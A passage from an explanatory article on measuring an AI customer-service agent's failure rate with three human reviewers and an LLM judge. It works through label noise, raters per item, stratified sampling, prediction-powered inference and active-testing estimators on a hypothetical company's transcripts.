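Wrong labels make the two judges look more alike. If each label is right with probability q, the measured gap in their accuracy averages 2q − 1 times the true gap. Suppose one judge is 85% accurate and the other 80% on a set of difficult transcripts, and reviewers' labels are right 80% of the time. The measured gap shrinks from five points to three. A majority of three reviewers is right 89.6% of the time, which widens the measured gap to about four points, 1.32 times as large. But with the same number of reviews, labelling each transcript once covers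 three times as many transcripts, which reduces the random error in the measured gap by a factor of 1.73. Dorner and Hardt show that the improvement from using three labels per transcript never exceeds a factor of 1.5, so it cannot make up for the smaller sample.

If the judges' mistakes are independent, the team would identify the better judge about 82% of the time with one label on each of 300 transcripts, and about 74% of the time with three labels on each of 100. The team could also request a third label only when the first two disagree. This gives the same majority verdicts with an average of 2.32 reviews per transcript and raises the success rate from 74% to about 78%, still below the 82% for single labels. Dorner and Hardt mention this strategy as a possible improvement on fixed voting but do not analyse it.

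Their proof covers only large budgets. For smaller ones, they checked almost five billion combinations of settings by computer and found no meaningful exception. But the result has conditions that a review team can easily violate:

- Labels must be right more often than wrong. Suppose the company intends the $60 booking change to count as a failure, but only 40% of reviewers read the rule that way. A majority of three would then be right only 35% of the time, so voting makes matters worse.
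- Label errors must not favour the worse judge. A judge tuned on one reviewer's labels may copy that reviewer's mistakes, then win a test that the same reviewer labelled.
- The aim must be to rank the judges. If the team wants to know how accurate a judge is, noisy labels mislead it: the judge that is 85% accurate would appear to be 71% accurate.

Even where the conditions hold, Dorner and Hardt recommend collecting several labels for each item in a small initial sample to find ambiguities in the instructions before labelling at scale.

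*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025; presented at AAAI 2026) often recommends more than ten raters per item. The researchers fitted a simulator to five sets of human labels and used it to compare two artificial models, one whose answers followed the same distribution as people's and one whose answers were a noisier version. They varied the total number of labels and the number per item to find the smallest total needed to tell the models apart reliably.

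The best number of raters depended mostly on the measure. Accuracy compares the most common human label with the model's most common answer. Total variation compares the whole spread of answers. For each label, it takes the difference between the share of people who chose it and the share of model answers that gave it, then adds up these differences.

| Labels | Accuracy: budget | Accuracy: raters per item | Total variation: budget | Total variation: raters per item |
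|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensive text, raters from 21 countries | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Tweets about jobs, point of view | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Tweets about jobs, job changes | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

For accuracy, these results mostly agree with Dorner and Hardt. A single label is a noisy but usable guide to the majority's opinion, though it can't show the spread of opinion because any item with one label looks unanimous. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) likewise recommend more items for matching the majority vote and more raters for capturing the range of opinion.

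There is some reason to doubt the very high numbers of raters. In the last row of the table, a budget of 250 ratings with 240 raters per item covers only one tweet. One tweet can be enough in the simulation because the worse model is noisier on every item. A real judge might handle bookings well and refunds badly, and a test with very few transcripts could miss the difference. The best number of raters also changed with the statistical criterion. When the aim was the narrowest confidence interval rather than the lowest p-value, total variation did best with one to eight raters on the same five sets of labels. Pandita and colleagues did not validate their results on newly collected labels.

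An earlier study of numerical ratings by much of the same group also supports using more raters. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) found that even five to ten responses per item were too few for many common measures.

All these simulations treated the raters of each item as unrelated to the raters of every other item. In practice, the same people rate many items, and their habits affect all of their ratings. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) resampled real labels while keeping track of who gave each one. It found that ignoring raters' identities had made differences between models look more certain than they were. On toxic comments, accounting for identities raised the budget needed for accuracy from 500 labels to 2,500, although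 one rater per item was still best. For a measure of the spread of opinion, the best number of raters per item rose from nine to 20 on toxic comments and from 40 to 100 on chatbot safety.

The table makes the advice on accuracy look more settled than it is. In this May 2026 study, accuracy on chatbot safety was best with 40 raters per item, whereas in the earlier simulation it was best with one. A team that only wants to compare two judges should still start with one label per item, since the theorem and most of the simulations support this, but it should not expect a few hundred labels to show which of two similarly accurate judges is better.

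### What is out of reach for three people

Three reviewers can give at most three independent opinions on a transcript. Getting ten opinions on each of 100 transcripts would take 1,000 reviews, or more than three weeks of the team's work, and seven of the ten experts would have to come from outside the team. The company might pay for that once, to settle a rule that affects thousands of customers, but it can't do that every week.

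A second review of some transcripts is enough to estimate how often two members disagree, catch slips in important cases and find rules that people interpret differently. The team therefore needs a way to choose which transcripts to review again.

### Early methods for choosing repeat reviews

In 2023 and 2024, researchers developed several methods for deciding whether to label a new item or get another label on an old one, or for deciding whom to ask. They tested these methods on small language models or simpler classifiers, mostly by hiding labels that people had already given and revealing them on request. The main aim was to train a model rather than estimate a rate, and a wrong label can do more harm in training than in a large average. The evidence on repeat labels for training was already mixed. Dorner and Hardt cite one study in which repeat labels helped when labels were very noisy,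 and another in which single labels were better for training language models at realistic noise levels.

Disagreement-Aware Active Learning, which Baumler, Sotnikova and Daumé (2023), in *Which Examples Should be Multiply Annotated?*, introduced, looks for a mismatch between the model's uncertainty and people's. The method first collects several labels on a small random sample and trains a second model to predict how much people will disagree. It then requests labels where the gap between the two entropies is largest:

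gap = | entropy of the model's prediction − predicted entropy of people's labels |.

Applied to the company's transcripts, with illustrative predictions, the rule would work as follows:

| Transcript | Judge's chance of failure | Predicted split among reviewers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund to the wrong card | 50% | 98% to 2% | 0.86 bits |
| $60 booking change | 95% | 60% to 40% | 0.68 bits |
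| Unclear flight change | 50% | 50% to 50% | 0 bits |
| $24 refund instead of $240 | 1% | 98% to 2% | 0.06 bits |

One label would probably be enough for the wrong-card refund. The booking change needs several because the judge is confident about it but reviewers disagree. The judge's uncertainty about the flight change matches the reviewers' disagreement, so the method does not select it for review. The method also misses the $24 refund, where the judge and the reviewers are confident in opposite answers, because it compares only their levels of uncertainty.

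Baumler and colleagues tested the method on hate speech and toxicity, where the model had to predict the whole spread of people's labels. Ordinary uncertainty sampling did worse than random choice on whether a comment was dehumanising, where two annotators disagreed 69% of the time, but better on whether it called for genocide, where they disagreed 37% of the time. Uncertainty sampling is designed to make the model certain, which is the wrong aim if people remain divided.

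On the dehumanising comments, the new method needed about 566 labels to reach the level that the best alternative reached with 1,022. The 566 include the labels used to train the disagreement predictor, and about 100 examples with several labels each were enough for that training. The method mostly chose new examples at first, but in the second half of training on toxicity, about two-thirds of its requests were for another label on an example that already had one. On toxicity with ten labels per comment, it did slightly worse than uncertainty sampling.

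The company could not easily copy this. Collecting three labels on each of 100 random transcripts would take a full week and yield very few disagreements to learn from. The predictor would learn more from a sample of flagged transcripts, but only about flagged transcripts.

ActiveLab, by Goh and Mueller (2023), in *ActiveLab*, assumes that each item has a correct label and asks where one more opinion would do most to establish it. It gives every item a score and requests labels for those with the lowest scores. For an item that already has labels, the score is a weighted average of three things:

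- the model's probability for the current consensus label;
- a probability for that label based on each reviewer's answer;
- an even guess, such as 50% for a pass-or-fail label, which keeps the score low when there are few reviews.

An item with no reviews gets the average of the model's confidence and the even guess, so new and old items can compete in one ranking. The method estimates the weights from how reliable the model and each reviewer have been. If all the weights are equal, the judge is 80% sure of "failure" and a typical reviewer matches the consensus 90% of the time, the scores are:

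| Transcript | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| One review, which says "pass" | (0.2 + 0.5 + 0.9) / 3 | 0.53 |
| Two reviews, which disagree | (0.8 + 0.5 + 0.9 + 0.1) / 4 | 0.58 |
| No reviews | (0.8 + 0.5) / 2 | 0.65 |
| One review, which says "failure" | (0.8 + 0.5 + 0.9) / 3 | 0.73 |

The team would therefore first recheck the reviewer who contradicted the judge, then read a new transcript, and then recheck a reviewer who agreed with the judge.

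In one test on sensor readings from a robot, ActiveLab started with 500 labelled examples and 1,500 unlabelled ones, and collected 100 labels per round. It produced more accurate models than random choice or ordinary uncertainty sampling. Goh and Mueller, whose company Cleanlab distributes the method, also report that repeat labels helped when annotators made mistakes, even with an unlimited supply of new examples. When annotators were perfect, labelling new examples was always better. The method is a sensible way to find slips, but it helps less with unclear cases such as the flight change.

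*ACTOR* (Wang and Plank, 2023) gave one model a separate output for each annotator, so that it learned to predict how each person would label a text. The most dependable selection rule combined these outputs and chose the texts with the highest entropy. On two hate-speech collections, with six and 18 annotators, the variation among the outputs tracked real disagreement much better than a single-output model's uncertainty did. With about 30% of the labels, the model performed almost as well as it did with all of them. In a preliminary test, asking every available annotator about fewer texts worked better than asking one annotator about more texts, which is the opposite of the best policy for estimating a rate.

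The annotators must stay long enough for the model to learn their habits. A stable team of three meets that condition, but each person's weekly reviews would give the model few failures to learn from.

Annotator-centric active learning first selects an item and then selects the person to label it. van der Meer, Falk and colleagues (2024), in *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks*, compared random assignment with three rules for choosing among the available annotators:

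- the one who has most often used the label that is rarest so far;
- the one whose previous items differ most in meaning from the new one;
- the one whose labelling record differs most from everyone else's.

On chatbot conversations with about 73 labels each, the approach used up to 38% fewer labels than training on the full set, with better results on most measures. But random assignment saved 37%, so nearly all of the saving came from asking one person at a time instead of all 73. With only three or four labels per item, the approach was only negligibly better than ordinary active learning. After one reviewer at the company has read a transcript, only two others remain, so the team can assign the second review at random.

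### Whether judges can predict human disagreement

A more recent paper, *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025), tests whether language models can identify divisive cases without a specially trained predictor. It compares asking a model what share of annotators would choose a label with asking for the most likely label ten times and counting the answers. Asking for the share tracked real disagreement better in 95% of the comparisons. On texts that divided people, models trained to reason on problems with one checkable answer did worse than comparable ordinary models, beating them in only 18% of comparisons. The models tested were from the DeepSeek-R1 generation and earlier, so the company should test its current judge before assuming that it has the same weakness.

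Studies from 2026 are more encouraging about finding the cases that divide reviewers, though not about measuring how much reviewers disagree on them. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026), 13 language models and three human coders classified 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. The models disagreed with one another much more on texts that also divided the coders. The three coders were the researchers, but a larger group of crowd workers also disagreed more on the same texts. The paper proposes using disagreement between models to choose texts for human review. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea, using the entropy of six models' votes to choose lines from tutoring sessions for experts to examine.

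A judge's uncertainty can also help identify transcripts that need another reviewer. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), models were less certain about questions on which people agreed less. But for most models, the most common mismatch was that the model answered "unknown" where an individual annotator took a side, so relying on a judge's "unknown" answers may send reviewers many cases they find easy. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) reports that five people agreed unanimously on only about a quarter of chatbot responses, and that a judge matched their most common answer better where they agreed more. The company should therefore trust its judge least on the transcripts that divide reviewers.

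People may disagree about a transcript even when models agree on it. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) reports that pairs of models gave conflicting safety labels to 10–20% of samples, and cites earlier findings that people disagree more often than models do. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) treats the gap between models' uncertainty and people's as something to correct with human data. A split between models is a good reason to request a second review, but the team also needs second reviews of randomly chosen transcripts to find disagreements that the models don't predict.

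### A procedure for a team of three

The company could divide its weekly budget like this:

| Use | Reviews |
|---|---|
| First reviews, one per transcript | 240 |
| Second reviews of 20 transcripts from the random baseline | 20 |
| Second reviews of 20 flagged transcripts, drawn at random | 20 |
| Extra reviews prompted by high stakes, doubt or a tie | 20 |

If the team keeps the same mix of transcripts, reading 240 instead of 300 increases standard errors by about 12%. In return, the team gets a growing set of transcripts that more than one reviewer has read. After ten weeks, this set would contain 200 random transcripts with about four failures, and 200 flagged ones with about 60. The team should calculate agreement separately for the two groups and rotate the pairs of reviewers at random, so that each reviewer shares transcripts with both colleagues.

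*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) shows how a second reviewer can help explain disagreement between a judge and human labels. One expert labelled 320 chatbot responses, and a second labelled 100 of them without seeing the first expert's labels or the judge's. On how each response treated the disputed claim, kappa was 0.54 between the two experts and 0.52 between the judge and human labels. Without the second expert's labels, the 0.52 might have seemed to reflect only the judge's errors.

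A second review is worth paying for when the stakes are high and the result could change what the company does. In the nut-allergy case, there was a 5% chance of a mistake, which would cause $100,000 of harm and cost $1,000 to prevent. Suppose a reviewer misses 20% of such mistakes and raises a false alarm on 2% of correct answers. If the first reviewer passes the transcript, the chance of a mistake falls to about 1.1%. The expected loss is then around $1,060, so the company should still pay $1,000 to prevent it. If a second reviewer independently passes the transcript too, the expected loss falls to about $220 and the company can leave the booking alone. Allowing for the chance that the second reviewer flags a mistake, the extra review saves about $760 on average.

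A transcript should get a second review when the first reviewer is unsure or ticks "both defensible", when the first reviewer contradicts a confident judge, or when several models disagree. If two reviewers disagree, the third reviewer reads the transcript. The 40 transcripts in the weekly overlap set should produce four or five such disagreements, which leaves about 15 reviews for the other cases. If more cases qualify, those with the most at stake should come first.

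These extra reviews need separate records. If the team rechecks only the transcripts that reviewers marked as failures, it will remove false alarms but leave missed failures in place, which lowers the reported failure rate. The team should store every original label, the reason for each extra review and any later correction, so that it can keep corrections to selected cases out of the estimate for the whole pool.

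All reviewers should label independently before they discuss anything:

1. The second reviewer sees the transcript and the rubric, but not the first label or the judge's verdict.
2. Each reviewer records a label, a short reason and the messages that support it. The software then locks the entry.
3. A third reviewer who is breaking a tie gets the transcript in the normal queue, with no sign that colleagues disagreed.
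4. The three compare reasons and decide whether the cause was a slip, an unclear case or a rule with two readings.
5. They correct slips, mark unclear cases as unclear, and send disputed rules to whoever owns the rubric.

If reviewers discuss a transcript before judging it, a confident colleague can sway the others, and the agreement figures will then reflect persuasion as well as judgment. Nakamura and colleagues kept their coders from discussing cases for a related reason. People who talk can settle on a shared interpretation that never gets written into the instructions, so a model can't use it. The team should therefore write each decision from step 4 into the rubric. In another project, described by He and colleagues, three experts independently labelled about 500 paragraphs of government policy every week for three months, then compared their disagreements and revised the rules each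 week.

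## Estimating failure rates from transcripts not chosen at random

If the hypothetical company's team reads only flagged transcripts, its reviews suggest a failure rate of about 30% instead of the true 1.975%. Reading more of them would only make the team more confident in this wrong estimate. If it read all 5,000 flagged transcripts, it would find 1,500 failures and know that the overall rate is at least 1.5%, but it would know nothing about the other 95,000 transcripts.

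Choosing transcripts by uncertainty causes a similar bias. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues point out in *Active Testing* (2021) that the cases a model is least certain about tend to be harder than average, so a sample of them will probably overstate its error rate. The team can still favour suspicious transcripts if it picks at random, knows each transcript's chance of being picked, and corrects for those chances afterwards.

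### Weighting by the inverse of the selection probability

Suppose the team draws 150 transcripts at random from the flagged group and 150 from the unflagged group. A flagged transcript then has a selection probability of 150/5,000, or 3%, and an unflagged one has 150/95,000, or 0.158%. To correct for the difference, the team divides each failure it finds by the selection probability of that transcript:

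estimated failure rate = (1 / N) × Σ yᵢ / πᵢ.

N is the size of the pool, and the sum runs over the reviewed transcripts. For each one, yᵢ is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, and πᵢ is its selection probability. A flagged failure counts as about 33 failures and an unflagged one as about 633. On average, the team finds 45 flagged failures and 0.75 unflagged ones, which gives 1,500 + 475 = 1,975 failures, the correct total.

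The method works because a failure with a 3% selection probability counts as 33.3 failures in the 3% of draws that include it and as zero in the rest, so it counts as 1 on average. This holds however bad the judge is. Statisticians call the method inverse-probability weighting, and *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) traces it to a 1952 paper by Horvitz and Thompson.

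The correction fails if some transcripts have no chance of selection. If a team reads only the 300 transcripts with the highest priority scores, every other transcript has a selection probability of zero, and no weighting of those 300 can account for the transcripts left out.

The team can read every transcript that is too urgent to leave to chance, count each one once, and draw a random sample from the rest. But it then can't use the urgent transcripts to learn about the rest of the pool. Reading the 200 most urgent flagged transcripts and 100 random others would give a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, compared with 0.69 points if the team drew the 200 at random from the flagged group and the 100 at random from the unflagged group.

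### Dividing 300 reviews between flagged and unflagged transcripts

Drawing a set number of transcripts from each group is called stratified sampling. With two groups, the standard error is

√( W₁² × p₁(1 − p₁) / n₁ + W₂² × p₂(1 − p₂) / n₂ ),

where W is a group's share of the pool, p its failure rate and n the number of reviews it gets. For the company, W is 5% for the flagged group and 95% for the unflagged one. These are the results of several ways to spend the week:

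| Flagged reviews | Unflagged reviews | Failures found, on average | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 15, by chance | About 285, by chance | 6 | 0.80 |
| 15 | 285 | 6 | 0.71 |
| 76 | 224 | 24 | 0.52 |
| 150 | 150 | 46 | 0.58 |
| 228 | 72 | 69 | 0.80 |
| 280 | 20 | 84 | 1.50 |
| 300 | 0 | 90 | No estimate for the pool |

The first row is the simple random sample. Fixing its split of 15 and 285 in advance is enough to lower the standard error, because the number of flagged transcripts no longer varies by chance.

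The standard error is smallest when the team reviews 76 flagged and 224 unflagged transcripts. To find this split, the team multiplies each group's size by the standard deviation of its labels, √(p(1 − p)), and divides the reviews in proportion. That gives 5,000 × 0.458 = 2,290 for the flagged group and 95,000 × 0.071 = 6,700 for the unflagged group, so about a quarter of the reviews go to flagged transcripts. This rule, called Neyman allocation, requires the failure rates the team is trying to estimate, but a rough guess from earlier weeks is enough, because any number of flagged reviews from 50 to 100 keeps the standard error below 0.54 percentage points.

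Reviewing more flagged transcripts, up to 76, helps the team find more failures and estimate the failure rate more precisely. Beyond 76, the team still finds more failures, but the estimate becomes less precise. Moving from 76 to 150 nearly doubles the failures found and reduces precision only slightly. With 228, the team finds eleven times as many failures as it would with a simple random sample and estimates the rate equally well. With 280, the estimate is nearly useless. In nine weeks out of ten, the 20 unflagged transcripts reviewed would contain no failure, and the estimate would be about 1.5%. In the other week, a single unflagged failure would count as 4,750 failures and push the estimate above 6%.

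A company that mainly wants to repair individual failures might reasonably choose 150 or 200 flagged reviews, but one that has promised a regulator a reliable failure rate should stay closer to 76. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) also distinguishes methods that spread tests to estimate performance from its own aim of finding which prompts need more runs to expose a hidden failure.

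Even the best split leaves very little evidence about the failures that the judge missed. The 224 unflagged reviews contain 1.1 failures on average, and in about a third of weeks they contain none. In those weeks, the standard error would be misleadingly small, whereas the Wilson interval for the unflagged group extends to a failure rate of 1.7%, or about 1,600 failures. The team should use an interval suited to small counts, or combine several weeks if the agent has not changed. Combining ten weeks would reduce the standard error to 0.16 points, and the unflagged reviews would contain about 11 failures.

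### Prediction-powered inference

Stratified sampling uses the judge to decide what to read. Prediction-powered inference uses it to improve the estimate itself. The team starts with the judge's failure rate for the whole pool, then uses a random sample of reviews to estimate how far off that rate is:

estimate = average judge label in the pool + average of (reviewer's label − judge's label) in the sample.

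The judge flags 5% of the company's pool. Suppose the team reviews 300 random transcripts and finds ten false alarms and one missed failure. The judge overcounted failures by nine, or 3% of the sample, so the estimated failure rate is 5% − 3% = 2%.

The estimate is right on average even if the judge is biased, but it isn't necessarily more precise than the reviewers' labels alone. For the company, the standard error would be 1.14 points, compared with 0.80 if the team ignored the judge. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a variance formula showing that, with a large pool, nearly all the uncertainty comes from estimating the judge's mistakes from the reviewed sample. This judge makes 3,975 mistakes on a pool with 1,975 failures, so its mistakes are harder to estimate from 300 reviews than the failures are.

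A tuned version corrects this by multiplying the judge's labels by a number λ in both parts of the formula. The best λ for a large pool is the covariance of the two labels divided by the variance of the judge's. For the company, λ is 0.295, almost exactly the difference between the failure rates of flagged and unflagged transcripts. The judge's flag then counts as roughly a 30% chance of failure instead of a certain failure, and the standard error falls to 0.71. Fixing 15 and 285 reviews in advance gives the same standard error, because both methods use the number of transcripts the judge flagged.

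### The halving limit

A better judge would allow larger savings, but Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove a limit on them in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's labels and the true ones, no unbiased method that treats the judge as a black box can make n random reviews worth more than n/(1 − ρ²) random reviews without the judge. If the judge is right at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds, ρ² is at most one half, so the judge can at best halve the number of human labels needed.

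The limit applies to the company, whose agent succeeds on 98.0% of transcripts and whose judge is right on 96.0%. The correlation between flags and failures is 0.46, so 300 random reviews combined with the judge's labels give an estimate about as precise as 381 random reviews alone. Raising the judge's accuracy might not help, because a judge that passed every transcript would be right 98.0% of the time, yet its labels would save no reviews.

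Dorner and colleagues also tested how much judges would save in practice, using a multiple-choice exam and a set of chatbot conversations. The best possible saving exceeded a factor of two only when leading models from 2024 judged a much weaker one. The theorem still applies to newer judges if the agents they judge have improved as much.

There are two ways around the limit. The first applies when a task is much easier to judge than to perform. If the judge makes only a fraction ε as many mistakes as the agent, the ceiling rises to 2/ε, so a judge that makes a quarter as many mistakes could make each label as useful as up to eight labels without the judge. A program that checks promised refund amounts against the payment system might be that accurate.

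The other is to stop drawing transcripts uniformly. The company's 300 reviews, split into 76 and 224, give an estimate as precise as 718 random reviews would, a gain of 2.4 times with the same flawed judge. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers only uniform sampling. Dorner and colleagues expect stratified methods to do somewhat better than their limit. But when they added a judge's labels to an already stratified sample of leading models' answers, the extra gain rarely exceeded a factor of two.

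### Active statistical inference

Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, combine prediction-powered inference with unequal selection probabilities. For the company, the method would work like this:

1. The judge gives each transcript a probability of failure, fᵢ.
2. The software sets each selection probability πᵢ in proportion to how large the judge's error is likely to be, scaled so that the probabilities add up to 300.
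3. It makes a separate random draw for each transcript, so the week's total will be close to 300 but not exact.
4. Reviewers label the selected transcripts.
5. The team calculates

estimate = (1 / N) × Σ [ fᵢ + ξᵢ (yᵢ − fᵢ) / πᵢ ],

where the sum covers the whole pool and ξᵢ is 1 if the team reviewed transcript i and 0 otherwise. An unreviewed transcript contributes the judge's probability. A reviewed one also contributes the judge's error, enlarged to stand for similar errors on transcripts that nobody read. If every πᵢ is the same, the method becomes prediction-powered inference.

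The ideal probability of selecting a transcript is proportional to √(E[(yᵢ − fᵢ)²]), the typical size of the judge's error. If the true probability of failure is 30% for flagged transcripts and 0.5% for unflagged ones, the typical error is 0.458 for a flagged transcript and 0.071 for an unflagged one. A flagged transcript should therefore be about 6.5 times as likely to be read, which again gives 76 reviews of flagged transcripts and 224 of unflagged ones.

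For yes-or-no labels, Zrnic and Candès use a simpler uncertainty score, twice the smaller of the two probabilities. This score works badly for rare failures. It is 0.60 for flagged transcripts and 0.01 for the others, so reviewers would be 60 times as likely to read a flagged transcript. The flagged group would get 228 reviews, and the standard error would be 0.80, no better than with a simple random sample. The company should use the square-root formula instead.

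The estimate is unbiased for any judge, as long as every selection probability is known and above zero. It beats random sampling if the scores show where the judge's errors are. Zrnic and Candès tested it on opinion surveys, census data and proteins, and report that it needed more than 80% fewer labels than a random sample without a model. They also describe a version that updates the model as labels arrive.

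A simulated example closer to transcript review shows a much smaller gain. GLIDE's *Uncertainty scores available*, a guide to a software library for such estimates, uses 2,200 conversations, 10% of which contain invented information, and a budget of 200 reviews. The random draw selected 183 conversations:

| Method | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's labels only | 4.7% | 3.8% to 5.6% |
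| Reviewers' labels, weighted | 7.5% | 3.7% to 11.3% |
| Active statistical inference | 8.8% | 5.2% to 12.3% |

The judge's interval is narrow but does not contain the true failure rate. Combining the judge's labels with the 183 reviews gave an estimate as precise as 208 reviews alone would give. Choosing transcripts by uncertainty could have added only a little precision, because the selection probabilities ranged from 7.9% to 10.1%, close to the 9.1% of uniform sampling. The simulation also calculated the uncertainty scores from the process that generated the data, which no real judge could do.

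### Active testing and LURE weights

Active testing chooses transcripts one at a time, so each label can influence the next choice. If the team updates the judge every night, it needs a method designed for labels collected this way. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) observes that most prediction-powered work on AI evaluation assumes that earlier results do not affect what people label next.

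Kossen and colleagues use a second model, the surrogate, to predict how badly the evaluated model has done on each item. For the company, the surrogate would be the judge, and the loss would be 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, which makes the average loss equal to the failure rate. The procedure is:

1. The surrogate predicts the loss on every transcript that reviewers have not yet read.
2. The software draws one at random, with probabilities q proportional to the predicted losses.
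3. A reviewer labels it, and the team records its loss and the probability with which the software drew it.
4. The team retrains the surrogate if it can afford to, and the cycle repeats until the budget runs out.
5. The team takes a weighted average of the recorded losses.

The weights come from the levelled unbiased risk estimator, or LURE:

estimate = (1 / M) × Σ vₘ × lossₘ,

vₘ = 1 + (N − M) / (N − m) × ( 1 / ((N − m + 1) × qₘ) − 1 ).

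M is the total number of reviews and m is the position of a review in the sequence. At step m, N − m + 1 transcripts remain. If all are equally likely to be drawn, the expression in the large brackets is zero and the weight is 1. If the software was ten times as likely to draw a transcript as in a uniform draw, the weight is close to 0.1. The fraction (N − M) / (N − m) accounts for the team never reading the same transcript twice. It is close to 1 for 300 reviews in a pool of 100,000.

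The estimate is unbiased even if the surrogate is poor, but a poor surrogate can make it less precise than random sampling. Precision also depends on how the team turns predictions into sampling probabilities. If it draws transcripts in proportion to their probability of failure, as the original method suggests, it will read about 228 flagged ones and get a standard error of 0.80. For a yes-or-no loss with correct probabilities, this rule always gives the same precision as random sampling, although it finds far more failures. Drawing in proportion to the square root of the probability lowers the standard error to 0.53, because the true loss is unknown when the software chooses transcripts. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) recommends this kind of root-mean-square score for the same reason.

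### Results on language models

Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, tested LURE on models that classified short texts, such as film reviews, financial news and possible hate speech. To save computation, they made the surrogate by giving another language model a few labelled examples in its prompt, and they never retrained it. With up to 400 labels, active testing typically reduced the estimation error by 25% to 50% compared with random sampling. The median reduction was 32% and the largest was about 80%.

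The paper measures squared error, and getting the same 32% reduction from random sampling would take about 47% more labels. That gain is useful but much smaller than the gain from the company's best split. A surrogate with 7 billion parameters worked well for evaluating a model ten times as large. Active testing also beat random sampling in most tests on harder exam questions.

These results may not carry over to rare failures in long transcripts. The most imbalanced collection contained 11% hate speech, while only 2% of the company's transcripts are failures. The loss also differed. It measured how little probability the model gave to the right answer, so every text contributed something, whereas 98% of the company's transcripts contribute nothing. Another reason for caution is that Purificato and colleagues compared eight strategies and found none that consistently beat random choice.

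In one case, active testing with a 70-billion-parameter surrogate did badly, and Berrada and colleagues traced the problem to wrong labels. People had mislabelled 67% of the 136 film-review sentences on which the evaluated model had its highest losses. Removing all 136 sentences restored the advantage of active testing. A company can't just delete the reviews that most contradict its judge, because some of them will be the failures it most needs to count.

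A team normally runs active testing only once, so it can't see how much the estimate would vary from run to run. Berrada and colleagues suggest estimating that variation by resampling the weighted losses. With at least 100 labels, intervals meant to contain the true error about 95% of the time did so about 94% of the time in most runs. The method has no theoretical guarantee because resampling doesn't account for how each choice depends on earlier ones.

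### Active surrogate estimators

LURE uses the surrogate to choose transcripts and then averages only the reviewed ones. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2022), in *Active Surrogate Estimators*, use the surrogate for the estimate too:

estimate = (1 / N) × Σ (surrogate's expected loss on transcript i),

with the sum over the whole pool. For the company, this is the judge's average probability of failure after the team has retrained it on the week's reviews. There are no weights, so the team can choose transcripts by any rule, including a fixed ranking. The paper proposes one called expected weighted disagreement. It resembles BALD, which favours transcripts on which plausible versions of the model disagree, but it gives more weight to disagreements that affect the estimated loss.

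This approach can beat LURE when labels are few or noisy, because a good surrogate can generalise from each label to similar transcripts, whereas a badly chosen early weight in LURE stays in the average permanently. Kossen and colleagues report better results than LURE on image classifiers. However, the surrogate's errors carry over into the estimate. If the judge gave unflagged transcripts an average failure probability of 0.3% instead of the correct 0.5%, the estimated failure rate would be 0.19 percentage points too low, and a surrogate that never learned from unflagged transcripts would not correct it. When Berrada and colleagues used surrogates that needed little compute and were not retrained, the estimates were strong in one test and much worse than LURE's in the others.

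### Prediction-Powered Active Testing

*Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, published in July 2026, adds a judge-based correction to LURE. It replaces each loss with

lossᵢ − λ × (judge's lossᵢ − average judge's loss in the pool)

and applies the LURE weights to the result. The correction averages zero over the pool, so subtracting it introduces no bias when λ is fixed. It helps because the judge has already explained part of the variation between transcripts, leaving less for the weights to magnify. The software then draws transcripts in proportion to the expected size of what remains. Setting λ to zero gives ordinary LURE.

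With the company's best λ of 0.295, a flagged failure becomes 0.72 and a flagged pass becomes −0.28. An unflagged failure becomes 1.01, so it counts for more than a flagged one. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues suggest λ = 1 for a judge whose losses closely follow the true ones and λ = 0.5 for a weaker judge. They also offer a way to estimate λ during the week. Doing so slightly biases the failure-rate estimate, but the bias shrinks as labels accumulate.

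If 30% and 0.5% are the right probabilities of failure, the methods would give these results on the company's pool:

| Method | Flagged reviews out of 300 | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample, reviewers' labels only | 15 | 0.80 |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | 15 | 1.14 |
| Prediction-powered inference, best λ | 15 | 0.71 |
| LURE, drawing by probability of failure | 228 | 0.80 |
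| LURE, drawing by its square root | 87 | 0.53 |
| Prediction-Powered Active Testing, best λ | 74 | 0.52 |
| Best fixed split | 76 | 0.52 |

The newest method only matches the fixed split, which a team can run from a spreadsheet, because a judge that sorts transcripts into just two groups provides no further information to use. To do better, the adaptive methods need scores that separate failures from passes within those groups. If the judge could identify 5,000 unflagged transcripts that contained 350 of the 475 missed failures, treating them as a third group would lower the standard error from 0.52 to 0.40.

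Ashouritaklimi and colleagues tested their method on numerical data and image classification, with 500 labels and 1,000 repetitions per experiment. It usually had a lower error than random sampling, LURE and the surrogate estimator, although the surrogate estimator was sometimes more accurate with very few labels. Random sampling had a lower error than LURE on the image tasks, probably because the surrogate predicted the losses poorly. The experiments included no language models, so the method's value for transcript review is untested.

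### When selection probabilities are too small

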